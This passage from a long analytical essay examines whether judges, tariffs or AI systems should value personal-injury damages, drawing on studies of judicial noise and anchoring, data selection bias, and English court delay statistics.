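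Other recent work is further from a real courtroom. *LexChain* (2025) grades language models on Chinese tort cases, partly on whether their total falls within a reasonable margin of a reference calculation. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five 2025 models to set compensation for employees in an invented discrimination case. All five awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. This is a high-school student's study with ten runs per model and version, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a sixteenfold spread is hard to dismiss. None of these tests measures how close a model would come to an English judge's award for a motorcyclist's leg injury.

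The type of loss matters at least as much as the type of model. *Assessment of damages ex machina?*, a lawyer's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates routine pecuniary losses, such as damage to a car, from losses that a court values in equity, such as bereavement or harm to reputation. It argues that machine learning can make the routine work more efficient. For bereavement, it proposes the smaller role of revealing patterns in past awards and helping judges stay consistent.

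The distinction is a good one because mistakes in the two tasks are caught in different ways. If a model estimates £2,800 for motorcycle repairs and the garage charges £3,400, everyone can see the error. There is no invoice for grief, so a model's figure can only be checked against other awards, which may themselves be too low. The paper concludes that machine learning should support human decisions, not replace them, and only if the data are good, people can follow the explanations and the individual claimant is fully compensated.

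### What governments have tried

France came closest to an official system of this kind. According to Weightmans' *Artificial intelligence in French personal injury claims*, a decree of 27 March 2020 authorised DataJust, a justice ministry project to extract data on personal injury damages, including the amounts claimed, from court decisions. The ministry wanted to turn the results into an official reference to inform victims and help judges choose a figure, though judges would still have made the awards.

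According to ActuIA, the decree attracted little notice at first because France was in lockdown. It later drew strong criticism, some of it from lawyers, although Sophie Ferry of the National Bar Council said the profession did not oppose the project in principle. ActuIA, citing the magazine Acteurs Publics, reports that the ministry decided on 13 January 2022 to abandon the project. After almost two years, the state had not produced even an advisory tool.

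Estonia does not appear to have built a robot judge for small claims, although the story that it did has spread widely, including among academics. *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l’évaluation du dommage corporel ?* (Petitprez and Bigot, 2020) repeats a version from the legal press in which the Estonian justice minister was only considering AI for disputes under €7,000, with a human supervising it. The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) keeps a register of 176 digital tools for courts, most of them European. Its *2ème rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026) records that nobody has yet reported a fully automated decision process without human supervision.

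Le Club des Juristes revived the French debate with *Intelligence Artificielle et justice civile*, the report that encouraged Vos. The report's recommendation covers "algorithmic systems, including AI", so either a learned model or a calculator that applied a published table would satisfy it. In Vos's summary, the reasoning depends on the machine having all the relevant authorities. That condition is hard to meet, and better access to court records would meet only part of it.

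### The cases that leave no judgment

Most injury claims settle, leaving no judgment for a model to learn from. In the 102,721 American civil cases that Lera and colleagues sampled, claimants settled 34%, lost 44% and won a judgment in only 22%. A model trained on awards would have roughly a fifth of such cases to learn from.

That fifth is not a random sample, because the parties tend to go to trial only when their forecasts of the result differ widely. If insurers pay promptly for well-documented knee injuries and fight the doubtful ones, the judgments will contain too many claimants whom the judge only half believed, and a model trained on them will undervalue well-documented knee injuries. If insurers instead settle small claims because a trial costs too much, the judgments will contain too many serious injuries. The direction of the error depends on which claims insurers settle, and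 the judgments do not record this.

Publication can narrow the sample further. Estienne and Colson (2022), in *Le recours à l'intelligence artificielle pour évaluer les préjudices*, cite an estimate that Belgium's free public database holds 0.47% of the country's court decisions. Other trial judgments mostly reach readers through paid journals, whose editors choose the ones they find interesting. Editors have little reason to publish routine injury cases, such as an ordinary broken wrist, but a machine would have to value these most often. Estienne and Colson conclude that Belgium lacked the data for machine assessment, and they would oppose it even with the data.

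A government could require courts to publish every judgment, so that editors no longer choose which ones are available. It could also require insurers to report their settlements confidentially, which would supply some of the missing claims. But a settlement reflects more than what an injury is worth. In the motorcyclist's case, it would also have reflected the cost of a trial and any doubt about liability. The builders would need to know whether the insurer admitted liability, and should rely mainly on the claims where it did.

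### Awards that copy earlier awards

Petitprez and Bigot worry that a judge who consults the machine and sees that most colleagues awarded about €18,000 will feel safer doing the same. The new award then enters the database and adds to the majority that the next judge sees. Eventually, they suggest, the machine's results could show every judge in agreement, even though each was following the last.

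Suppose awards for an injury range from €14,000 to €22,000, and each new group of judges sets awards half as far from the middle figure as the last group did. After three groups, the range shrinks from €8,000 to €1,000. This is an improvement if the original differences were only noise, but some of those claimants really had suffered more than others, and the model would gradually lose the evidence of it. Unless the builders adjusted the old awards for inflation, the middle figure would also stay at €18,000 while prices rose. After ten years of 3% inflation, it would buy what €13,400 buys today.

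Ideas about what deserves compensation also change. French courts used to treat the lost chance of marrying and raising a family as part of other losses, but later recognised it as a separate loss. Petitprez and Bigot doubt that a system trained on the earlier awards could have made that change, because those awards included no separate sums for that loss.

Software can influence judges. Belgian courts calculate future losses with a program by Christian Jaumain, a retired professor of actuarial science, who recommends new interest and inflation rates to its users every year. The judges' own guidance had suggested a discount rate of 1% since 2012, but Estienne and Colson report that many judges prefer Jaumain's figures, which have produced negative discount rates. For a loss of €10,000 a year over 20 years, a rate of −1% gives about €222,600, while 1% gives €180,500. The program was able to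 move awards away from an outdated figure, to claimants' benefit, because Jaumain takes his rates from the economy and not from earlier judgments.

To break the loop, a court could label every award the machine had influenced and keep it out of later training data. It would also need a continuing supply of independent awards, so judges would have to value a random sample of claims without seeing the machine's figure. Appeals could not replace that sample, because people appeal when they dislike a result, and training a model only on their cases would bring back the selection problem. Random sampling would make some claimants wait for a judge so that the machine could stay accurate for everyone else.

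### Pay gaps that become damages

Damages for lost earnings depend on what the claimant would have earned, and for a child or a student there is little evidence of that except what similar people earn. Suppose the statistics show expected pay of £28,000 a year for a young woman and £32,000 for a young man. Over 20 years at the current English discount rate, the £4,000 difference is multiplied by 18.99, so the woman would receive about £76,000 less for the same injury. If the data also recorded race, a model could carry a racial pay gap into awards in the same way.

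Some builders deliberately include sex as a variable. *Predictive models for the assessment of bodily harm* presents a Spanish formula for road-accident compensation that uses age, sex, injury scores and days in hospital. In its best version, the effect of a day in hospital on compensation differs between men and women. This may well have made the predictions more accurate, but accuracy here means agreement with the existing system, including any unfairness in it.

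Occupation and part-time work carry much of the same information as sex, so deleting the column for sex is not enough. A better remedy is to set future earnings from a single table for all workers with the same qualifications, and then to test the system on pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's sex or race. Defendants have the serious objection that damages are supposed to put the claimant where she would have been without the injury, and the single table gives her more than that if employers would have underpaid her. The answer depends on whether the law should take discrimination into account when predicting her earnings or refuse to build it into an award. A legislature or an appeal court should decide this openly rather than leave it to the developer's choice of dataset.

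### The sum claimed and the way the claim is written

People's estimates shift towards any number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that language models' answers shift in a similar way, particularly when those answers are uncertain. A damages claim always includes a number that could have this effect, the amount the claimant has asked for.

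Pu and colleagues also gave two of their systems the sums claimed and the Court's reasoning about compensation. The average error fell from €18,220 to €8,810 for one system and from €16,571 to €8,819 for the other. Part of this gain arises because the reasoning often shows that the Court awarded nothing, not because of anchoring on the sums claimed. But it would be easy to mistake a system that relies on the claimant's figure for one that can value an injury.

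Awards made by human judges also rise with the sum claimed. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* analyses fatal medical negligence cases in which courts awarded about 18% of what the families asked for, and each extra €100,000 claimed was associated with €6,000 to €7,000 more in damages. Families with worse losses may reasonably claim more, so this does not prove that the claims anchored the judges. Anyone who trains a model on such awards will find that the sum claimed is an excellent predictor and will be tempted to use it as an input.

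To remedy this, the system should produce its figure before it receives the sum claimed or the defendant's offer. If the law forbids an award above the sum claimed, a separate rule can apply that limit afterwards.

The outcomes and the facts of past cases can also push a model's decisions in opposite directions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found this in tests on borderline approval decisions, which did not involve damages. If the same holds for injuries, cases of catastrophic injury would raise the award for a broken leg through their large sums and lower it by making that injury look minor. The choice of cases would then affect the figure even if every case was relevant. Fixed rules for choosing them would at least prevent each side from selecting the cases that favor it.

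Wording is harder to control. One response is to make the model work through a fixed list of questions. *Soppia* (Araujo, 2025) does this with the 12 criteria for non-pecuniary damages in Brazilian labour law, so that a vivid account of one criterion does not crowd out the others. A court could also run several neutral rewordings of each file, award the middle figure, and send the case to a judge if the figures differed widely. This would catch unstable answers, but not consistently wrong ones.

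Lawyers have always tried to phrase a claim to suit the judge, but they get one attempt and must guess at the effect. With access to the same model, a claimant's solicitor could test a hundred versions of a witness statement overnight and file the one that produced the highest figure. The insurer's solicitor could use the same method to lower it. The court can limit this by taking the medical facts from a standard form that the doctor completes, and by minimising the influence of the parties' own prose on the figure. But the court would then again be deciding in advance which facts count, and the form might not ask about the dancer's work.

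## Whether rules are more consistent than judges

A rule-based program is almost by definition at least as consistent as judges. The benefit of this consistency depends on how much judges disagree now and how much disagreement would remain about the facts the rule needs.

### Many judges, one file

The spread of real awards for injuries of similar severity overstates noise, because the cases still differ. One broken leg heals in four months and another in ten, and a good court will award different sums for them. In 1989 Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein measured this spread in jury verdicts from Florida and Kansas City, sorting the injuries into nine grades of severity. *Putting a Price on Pain and Suffering* reports that 147 law review articles had cited their work by May 2005.

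The economist Kip Viscusi examined more than 10,000 closed product liability claims and found that payments for non-pecuniary harm varied systematically with the claimant's economic losses, the type of injury and the legal basis of the claim. This is evidence against the complaint that such payments are random, but it does not show that they were fair, because the legal basis of a claim does not affect how much pain the claimant suffered.

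If judges' inconsistencies are unrelated to the differences between cases, the two parts combine like this:

(spread of awards)² = (real differences between cases)² + (noise)²

Each term in brackets is a standard deviation, which measures how far figures typically lie from their average. Suppose awards for broken legs have a standard deviation of £5,000, and differences between the injuries justify a standard deviation of £4,000. The noise is then £3,000, because 5,000² − 4,000² = 3,000². But nobody can work out the £4,000 from a set of judgments.

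Researchers avoid this problem by giving many judges the same file, an exercise psychologists call a noise audit. Since the case is identical, any spread in their decisions is noise.

A court that allocates cases at random could instead compare its judges' average awards. If Judge A averages £16,000 and Judge B £20,000 over several hundred cases each, the cases are unlikely to explain the gap. But the averages can match even if Judge A awards more than Judge B for fractures and less for scars, so that a claimant's award still depends on which judge hears the case. Comparing averages also doesn't detect a judge who gives different awards for similar injuries on different days.

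Giving every judge the same file has weaknesses too. Judges at a conference read a page or two, with no barrister to point out comparable awards and no claimant waiting for the money, so they may be more careless than in court. But the shared file also removes a source of inconsistency in real litigation, where two claimants with identical injuries may have different doctors and lawyers.

Much of the American research concerns juries, which often set damages there. In the best-known early study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 8,000 civil and criminal cases how they would have decided without the jury. As Wissler, Hart and Saks (1999) recount in *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judge and jury agreed on the verdict in 79% of injury cases, and juries that found the defendant liable awarded 20% more on average than the judge would have. This difference in averages doesn't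 show how much awards varied between similar cases. It would be the same if juries always gave 20% more or if they gave double in half of a set of similar cases and 60% less in the rest.

Judges may be somewhat more consistent than jurors. In *Punitive Damage Decision Making*, citizens' compensatory awards varied more than trial judges' in some conditions. But the defendant's wealth, which doesn't change what an injury is worth, influenced the judges' compensatory awards slightly more than the citizens'.

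### How far apart judges are

In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked 242 judges at a conference in Ohio to value one injury. A delivery truck had sideswiped a 31-year-old schoolteacher, and surgeons had amputated his right arm. The delivery company admitted liability and had settled the claims for medical costs and lost earnings, so only the non-pecuniary damages remained.

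The median award among the 36 judges who answered the plainest version was $750,000. A quarter of them awarded $325,000 or less, and another quarter awarded $1.25 million or more. Even leaving out the most extreme judges, the teacher could receive nearly four times as much in one courtroom as in another. A few very large awards raised the average to $1,278,000, which was higher than about three-quarters of the awards.

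An English judge would start from a published range of awards for the loss of an arm, which should make awards vary less from judge to judge. The Ohio figures are therefore a better guide to how judges decide with little help than to the decisions a machine would replace in London.

Rachlinski and colleagues also tested 115 Canadian judges, most of whom had served five to ten years. The case file described a trial without a jury. The claimant, a software programmer, still had a stiff neck, bad headaches and a numb left hand four years after a road accident. The researchers expected awards of C$30,000 to C$50,000.

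The study ran at three annual conferences, and each time half the judges received a version with no figures in it. Those judges' median awards were C$45,000 in 2010, C$87,500 in 2011 and C$55,000 in 2013. Inflation cannot explain the differences, since the highest median came in the middle year. Each group had only 14 to 19 judges, so the medians may differ only because different judges attended. A claimant's award depends even more on chance, because a single judge sets it.

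### Numbers that should not matter

The other Canadian judges read an additional sentence reminding them that awards for pain and suffering could not exceed the limit set by the country's Supreme Court, which rose with inflation from C$332,236 to C$367,160 over the three conferences. Every judge already knew that a limit existed, and the injury was worth far less. Even so, the reminder had an anchoring effect. The median award was C$85,000 among judges who read the reminder and C$57,500 among those who did not.

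Most of the Canadian effect came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the limit, where the median award rose from C$45,000 to C$100,000. When the reminder was not attributed to anyone, the median rose only from C$55,000 to C$60,000. A judge might reasonably take a defendant's concern about the maximum as a sign that the claim was large. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but think the description of the injury gave the judges enough information to ignore the hint.

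The same team found larger effects in the United States. New judges in New York awarded a median of $100,000 for a similar injury, but $250,000 if told of a $750,000 limit. In an earlier experiment, some federal magistrate judges first ruled on a hopeless motion to dismiss a case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, but they then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who never saw it.

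In one experiment, administrative law judges valued the distress of a secretary whose supervisor had racially abused and then fired her. The secretary mentioned a similar claimant on a television court show. When she didn't say how much that claimant had received, the judges' median award was $6,250. When she said it was $415,300, their median award was $50,000. Asking the judges to explain their awards made no difference. This is discouraging because the duty to give reasons is one of the main safeguards of a human decision, though the result comes from a short written exercise.

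Each of these numbers may have carried some information. Perhaps a claimant who compares herself with someone who won $415,300 has suffered more than the file suggests. Rachlinski and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of criminal sentences. They asked 62 Dutch judges to sentence two unrelated offenders, one for an assault in the victim's home and one for manslaughter. The average sentence for the assault, including suspended time, was 0.14 years among judges who took it first and 0.76 years among those who had just sentenced the killer. The manslaughter case contained no information about the assault, so the order alone must have influenced them.

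The effect on the manslaughter sentence was too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that anchors matter less when judges already know the usual outcome for that kind of case. If the same is true of damages, anchors would affect the award for a routine fracture, which has dozens of reported awards, less than the award for an unusual injury. The experiments do not test this directly.

Real cases are harder to interpret, because badly injured people also ask for more. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of judges in Taiwan, who relied heavily on the parties' own figures when setting compensation for the unlawful use of land. But they also cite an analysis of videotaped American juries, which concluded that lawyers' figures are less of a danger than claimed once jurors deliberate. A judge sitting alone has no colleagues to dismiss an absurd demand, though the opposing lawyer can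 still attack it.

A program that looks up an injury in a table doesn't take the claimant's demand as an input, so the demand can't influence the award and nobody has to hide it. This is an advantage over both a judge and a language model that reads the whole file, and it would remain even if judges were otherwise perfectly consistent.

### Why examples help only a little

Anchoring seems to affect how people turn an impression into a number. In an experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave a lower weight for a giraffe. Their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. They still pictured the same animal, but a pound now seemed like more weight to them.

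If damages work in the same way, two judges may agree that an amputated arm is much worse than a stiff neck and still award very different amounts for the arm. How a lawyer divides up a claim can also change the award. Mock jurors awarded more for two years of pain when the lawyer asked for $10 an hour, which resembles a modest wage, than when he asked for $7,300 a month, which resembles a good salary. Both requests come to about $175,000.

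The natural remedy is to show judges what courts have awarded for other injuries. Rachlinski and colleagues tried this with half of the Ohio judges, describing three awards upheld on appeal: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for an amputated leg with crippling back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage. They also varied how much the victim received in a television case the teacher mentioned: $150,000, $10 million or an unstated sum.

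| Sum the teacher mentioned | Examples shown | A quarter awarded no more than | Median | A quarter awarded at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | No | $225,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| None | No | $325,000 | $750,000 | $1,250,000 |
| $10 million | No | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $150,000 | Yes | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| None | Yes | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
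| $10 million | Yes | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The examples halved the gap between the medians for the low and high remarks, from $500,000 to $250,000. But they also raised the median award among judges who heard no sum from $750,000 to $1 million, close to the award for the leg. These judges still disagreed almost as much as before, with the upper figure falling only from 3.8 to 3.3 times the lower one. A second statistical analysis found no clear effect of the $10 million remark in the first place, so even the partial success is uncertain.

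Three cases provide little guidance, and better cases might help more. *From Meaning to Money* reports that meaningful reference numbers helped mock jurors choose awards that matched their own sense of the claimant's suffering. This is slightly different from helping jurors agree, because two jurors with different views of the suffering would each express their view more accurately and still choose different awards.

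A tighter rule leaves less room for anchors. According to a post about the judges study on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, well-designed constraints, such as sentencing guidelines, can limit the influence of irrelevant numbers but may create structural problems. The Canadian limit is a badly fitting constraint. It prevents very large awards, as intended, but it doesn't help judges set small ones and gives them a large number to think about. Rachlinski and colleagues cite earlier research in which limits on damages increased awards in minor cases.

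A full tariff avoids this because the judge no longer decides how much money an injury is worth. The tariff sets the amount for minor injuries as well as the maximum for the worst ones.

### Disagreement between doctors

A consistent rule can produce inconsistent awards if its inputs vary. If doctors were evenly split between eight and nine points of disability for the 40-year-old Italian claimant, the noise in his award would be about €1,560, or 10%. The two sides in the Milan case were ten points apart, but they had money at stake, and independent doctors might have been much closer.

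How much a medical disagreement matters also depends on the shape of the rule. Take the simple formula of £4,000 plus £1,000 for each month of recovery, and compare it with an invented tariff that pays £14,000 for a recovery of six to twelve months and £20,000 for a longer one. Three doctors forecast how long a broken leg will take to heal:

| Forecasts in months | Awards under the formula | Noise | Awards under the tariff | Noise |
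|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 | £12,000, £13,000, £14,000 | £816 | £14,000 each time | £0 |
| 11, 12 and 13 | £15,000, £16,000, £17,000 | £816 | £14,000, £14,000, £20,000 | £2,828 |

With bands, a small disagreement between doctors makes no difference to the award in the middle of a band but can change it a lot near the edge. A claimant near the edge therefore has a strong reason to look for a pessimistic doctor, and the insurer has a strong reason to look for an optimistic one. The formula leaves them less money to argue over. However, it raises the award for each extra month a doctor predicts, so every claimant has some reason to argue, including those in the middle of a band who would otherwise have had none.

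Courts can deal with a conflict between two experts by having the parties jointly appoint one doctor. This removes the visible disagreement and makes the file look more certain, but if another doctor would have given a different rating, the award still depends on which one the parties chose. Averaging two independent ratings would reduce this noise by a factor of √2, or about 30%, but it would require a second examination. For a minor injury, that examination might cost more than the error it prevents.

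To measure how much noise the medical evidence adds, researchers would have to send the same patients to several doctors without telling any doctor what the others concluded, as in the test for judges. A government that automated the last step without running this test would know that its program treated the same evidence consistently, but it wouldn't know whether the whole system gave similar awards for similar injuries.

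### Language models that agree with one another

A language model could do some of the classification by reading the medical report and deciding whether a claimant's anxiety is minor. Some evidence suggests that models would do this more uniformly than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether something was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally followed the human ones but varied less. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagreed far more than models did on legal questions, even when the researchers changed the type of model, its settings and the wording of the prompt.

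Neither study involved setting a sum of money, and reasonableness usually matters to liability rather than the amount of damages. Gemini's wide range of awards in the invented discrimination case suggests that models that agree on whether a driver was careless may still disagree about what a broken leg is worth. The studies support using a model to classify an injury more than letting it choose the award.

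The models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also sometimes treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. This would do no harm for most of a tariff, since a nine-month injury should always go in the same band. But it would matter for the exceptional whiplash uplift, because a model that applied a narrow definition of "exceptional" would refuse the uplift to the injured violinist every time. A noise audit would not detect this problem, because the refusals would be consistent.

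The models also gave answers more favourable to governments and corporations than people did. Insurers usually pay the awards in injury claims, so a similar leaning would lower those awards if it carried over to damages. Averaging several models' answers would not remove the leaning, because averaging only cancels errors that differ between models. A panel of judges could also share a bias, but people disagree with each other more than the models do, so averaging cancels more of their errors.

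### When the tariff is closer and still underpays

Consistency is only part of accuracy. A program that awarded £1 to every claimant would have no noise at all. To compare a judge with a tariff, one needs a measure that counts both noise and bias, and statisticians generally use the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error here is the award minus the sum the claimant should have received. The formula squares each error and averages the results, so overpayments and underpayments don't cancel out. Bias is the average error. The second term is the variance of the errors around that average.

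Suppose that judges' awards for a broken leg are right on average, with noise of £2,500. A tariff for the same injury pays £1,500 too little on average and ignores real differences between claimants, which have a standard deviation of £1,500. Ignoring these differences makes the tariff's errors vary from one claimant to another, so this variation belongs in the second term. It is not strictly noise, because the same facts always bring the same sum.

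| | Bias² | Variation² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0 | £2,500² = 6.25 million | 6.25 million |
| Tariff | £1,500² = 2.25 million | £1,500² = 2.25 million | 4.5 million |

The tariff's awards are typically closer to the right sum than the judges' awards. The square root of its score is £2,121, against £2,500 for the judges. But the tariff underpays on average, and if the errors follow a bell curve, it would underpay 84% of claimants, while judges would underpay half.

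Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether one pays awards or receives them. An insurer that pays 1,000 of these awards can largely ignore the judges' noise, because the high awards offset the low ones. Its total bill would typically be off by about £79,000, or £79 a claim, whereas the tariff would save it about £1.5 million. A claimant usually has one injury and one award, so he bears the full effect of either the judges' noise or the tariff's bias, and has no later case in which to make up a loss.

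If the government raised every sum in this tariff by £1,500, the bias would disappear and the error would fall to 2.25 million, little more than a third of the judges' error. A tariff can therefore be consistent without paying low awards. When a government introduces a tariff that pays less than the courts did, as England's did for whiplash, it is making a separate choice to save money.

Averaging three independent valuations would also make judges' awards more consistent. It would reduce the noise from £2,500 to £1,443 (£2,500 divided by √3) and give an error of 2.08 million, slightly lower than even the corrected tariff's. But it would take three times as much judicial work, and claimants already wait too long for one judge.

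The doctors' disagreement changes the result again for the claimant whose forecast is 11, 12 or 13 months. If judges respond to each month as the smooth formula does, the disagreement adds about 0.67 million to their error and 8 million to the tariff's. The judges' total error is then 6.92 million, well below the tariff's 12.5 million. The tariff keeps its advantage for someone in the middle of the band, and an average over all claimants would hide both results.

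A deeper difficulty with the calculation is that it requires a right answer. Medical bills have one, but for pain there is "no 'correct' general damages award", according to one article that Rachlinski and colleagues cite. They go further and argue that judges construct an award from whatever is in front of them rather than measure one that already exists. A researcher can use the average award of a large panel of judges instead, but that makes judges unbiased by definition. If they all undervalue psychological injuries, the panel's average will be too low, and a tariff that compensated such injuries properly would look biased upwards.

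The criticism that judges' awards are noisy is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on knowing the correct award. If one judge awards $325,000 for the teacher's arm and another awards $1.25 million, at least one of them is wrong.

### Unlike injuries, equal sums

Critics of tariffs reply that consistency means treating unlike cases differently as well as treating like cases alike. They consider a tariff that sets the same sum for a dancer and an office worker with the same fracture as inconsistent as two judges who award different sums to two office workers with that fracture. Lord Marks made this kind of complaint about the whiplash tariff.

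The objection is sound, and the calculation above already includes it in the tariff's error, as the £1,500 of real differences that the tariff ignores. But an individual hearing helps the dancer only if judges notice what is different about her and the extra money is large enough relative to the noise. Suppose she should receive £1,500 more than the office worker, and different judges hear the two claims. With noise of £2,500 in each award, the gap between the awards has noise of £3,536, so she would receive less than he does about a third of the time. A tariff would wrongly award them the same amount, but it would never award her less than him.

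The judges do much better when the differences are larger. If the fracture ended her career and she should receive £6,000 more, they would put the two in the wrong order less than 5% of the time, while the tariff would always underpay her badly. So the case for a rule is strongest where claimants differ a little and judges differ a lot, as they may with minor injuries, and weakest where a few claimants have suffered far more than the rest.

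Drafters can respond by adding categories, such as a separate row for people whose work depends on the injured limb. Each new row lets the tariff account for more differences between claimants, but somebody has to decide who belongs in it. An amateur who dances four evenings a week would have a good argument for inclusion, and assessors would disagree about it. Beyond some point, the added inconsistency in classifying people outweighs the benefit of finer categories.

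The alternative is to keep the table simple and let unusual claimants leave it for an individual valuation. That limits judicial noise to the cases where judgement is most useful. But much then depends on who is allowed to leave, and the same test can check whether judges decide this consistently. Researchers would give many judges a file like the dancer's, and another that differs only in that the claimant is an office worker, and count how often each claimant is allowed to leave the table. If some judges allow the dancer to leave and others don't, the inconsistency has moved from the size of the award to the decision about who gets an individual valuation.

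## Why human adjudication takes so long

Sir Geoffrey Vos contrasts the two years that human adjudication takes with a machine's few minutes. In a broken-leg claim, most of the two years passes while the leg heals, the doctor writes a report, the insurer investigates and the case waits for a courtroom. The judge spends less than two days valuing the injury. A machine could save the time that people now spend assessing damages, and any waiting that this work causes.

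### The stages of a claim

An English injury claim that goes to trial has ten stages. Some overlap, since an insurer can investigate the collision while the claimant recovers.

| Stage | How long it takes | Who is assessing quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and prognosis | Until the injury heals or a doctor can forecast the outcome | Nobody |
| Medical report | Depends on the doctor and the injury | The doctor grades the injury but does not price it |
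| Liability response | Usually up to three weeks to acknowledge the claim and three months to investigate | Nobody |
| Negotiation | Up to the parties | Both sides |
| Issue of proceedings (the formal start of the lawsuit) | Part of the wait for a hearing | The claimant's side, which estimates a value |
| Directions (the court's timetable for evidence) | Part of the wait for a hearing | The lawyers, when they update their figures |
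| Listing (fixing a hearing date) | Median of 41 or 55.9 weeks from issue to hearing, depending on the size of the claim | Nobody |
| Hearing | From under an hour to several days | The judge |
| Judgment | The same day for most small claims, but months in the worst cases | The judge |
| Payment | Normally due within 14 days | Nobody |

The official statistics cover only the stretch from issue to hearing, when hardly anyone is valuing the injury.

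### More than a year for a larger claim

The county court hears most civil claims in England and Wales. In April to June 2026, the median time from issue to trial was 41 weeks for small claims and 55.9 weeks for larger ones, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The means were higher, at 48.5 and 69.1 weeks.

The median wait is the one in the middle when all the waits are ranked from shortest to longest. The mean is the total divided by the number of claims, so a few very long waits pull it up. Five claims that waited 40, 50, 56, 70 and 130 weeks would have a median of 56 and a mean of 69, almost exactly the real figures for larger claims. If the slowest took 180 weeks instead, the mean would rise to 79 and the median would not change. The median is the better guide to what a claimant can expect, but the gap between the two figures shows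 that some people wait much longer.

Larger claims have been getting faster. Legal Futures' *"We're making progress" says minister as county court delays fall* reports that their median time for the whole of 2025 was 60.7 weeks. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026) reports 37.6 weeks for small claims in the first quarter of 2026, but they slowed again to 41 weeks in the second. The mean times for both are still about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

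The figures in the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) measure the time from the issue of a claim to the first hearing date, so they exclude the months before the lawsuit and any wait for a judgment after the hearing. They also cover only claims that reach trial. In 2025 defendants contested 279,000 claims, and the courts held 54,000 trials. The figures don't separate injury claims from boundary disputes, although the motorcyclist's lawyers would mainly want to know about injury claims.

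Courts abroad count different things, so ranking them by speed would be misleading. In the Czech Republic in 2025, the average civil case in the district courts took between 180 days in the Plzeň region and 280 in the Brno region, from arrival to resolution. Regional courts, which handle more complicated cases, took 689 days at first instance. The justice minister, quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Justice není přetížená, míní Tejc. Délka soudních řízení se loni opět zkrátila*, said that 99% of judges' posts were filled and that the courts were not generally overloaded. Complicated cases can evidently take almost two years even where there is no shortage of judges.

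Romania has a shortage of judges. Dima (2026) reports in *Dosarele din instanțe ar putea aștepta peste patru ani până la repartizare* that the average contested case in the lowest courts took 195 days in 2021 and 242 in 2025, an increase of 24%. Over the same period, the number of judges fell by 6%, to 4,319, while the lowest courts received 19% more cases that needed a real decision.

### Missing judges and paper files

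The House of Commons Justice Committee investigated the English delays and published its findings in *Work of the County Court* (July 2025). The MPs blamed rising demand, difficulty in recruiting and keeping staff, and a growing number of people without lawyers, according to extracts in Civil Litigation Brief's *The House of Commons Justice Committee* (2025). Delays had been increasing since 2012, before the pandemic made them worse.

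Vos and Birss had given evidence to the inquiry that March, recorded in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Vos said that a national competition for 100 district judges, who hear most county court cases, had produced only about 50. The next competition sought 80 for London and the south-east alone. Birss said the courts needed more than 80 but had asked for the number they thought they could recruit. Part-time judges fill some of the gap, hearing around 40% of civil work, which is twice the share Vos would like. He said they tend to be slower because they sit less often.

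The regional figures support this explanation. The Civil Justice Council (2025), which advises on civil procedure, cites an official study of online money claims in which eight in ten of the slowest fifth of courts were in London or the south-east. In Legal Futures' *Don't be fooled by the civil court statistics* (2026), the head of legal operations at Express Solicitors, a claimant firm, puts delays at 193 days in Yorkshire, 309 in London and 488 at Canterbury. All these courts apply the same rules. The cases may differ somewhat from place to place, but litigants in Canterbury are unlikely to need two and a half times as long to prepare as those in Yorkshire.

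Processing paper claims has caused delays that have nothing to do with judges. Many claims start at a national processing centre in Northampton, and Vos said that files used to sit there for six months or more before reaching a local court, which could then list a small claim within weeks. He thought the problem had eased by 2025. He guessed that issuing a claim online instead of sending it through Northampton saves roughly ten weeks.

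The government had spent years trying to replace paper in the county court. The Justice Committee concluded that the programme was over-ambitious and had under-delivered, leaving the court with a mixture of old software, new software and paper. Vos expected only 23% of cases to be digital from beginning to end once the work finished. The designers had started with the simplest cases, and their system struggled when a claim had several defendants at different stages.

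Delay also creates work that causes more delay. A justice ministry official told the committee that 80% of emails to the Northampton centre came from people chasing their cases. Staff who answer these emails have less time to process cases, so more people write in. Only 60% of the 865,000 calls to the centre in the year to March 2025 got through, after an average wait of more than 24 minutes.

Software can also cause delays. Express Solicitors describes a case in which the online damages portal wrongly listed two minor applications as trials, required a hearing fee and struck out the whole claim when nobody paid it. The firm needed two months to reverse the strike-out, and the claim lost its trial date and was delayed by a further six months. This is one firm's account of one claim, but it is relevant to automating awards because no judge had decided to end the case.

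### Full lists and unready parties

A courtroom can be overbooked and underused in the same week, because many cases collapse at the last moment when the parties settle or one of them does not turn up. Birss told the MPs that courts therefore list more cases than they have time to hear, and that delays would be longer if they did not.

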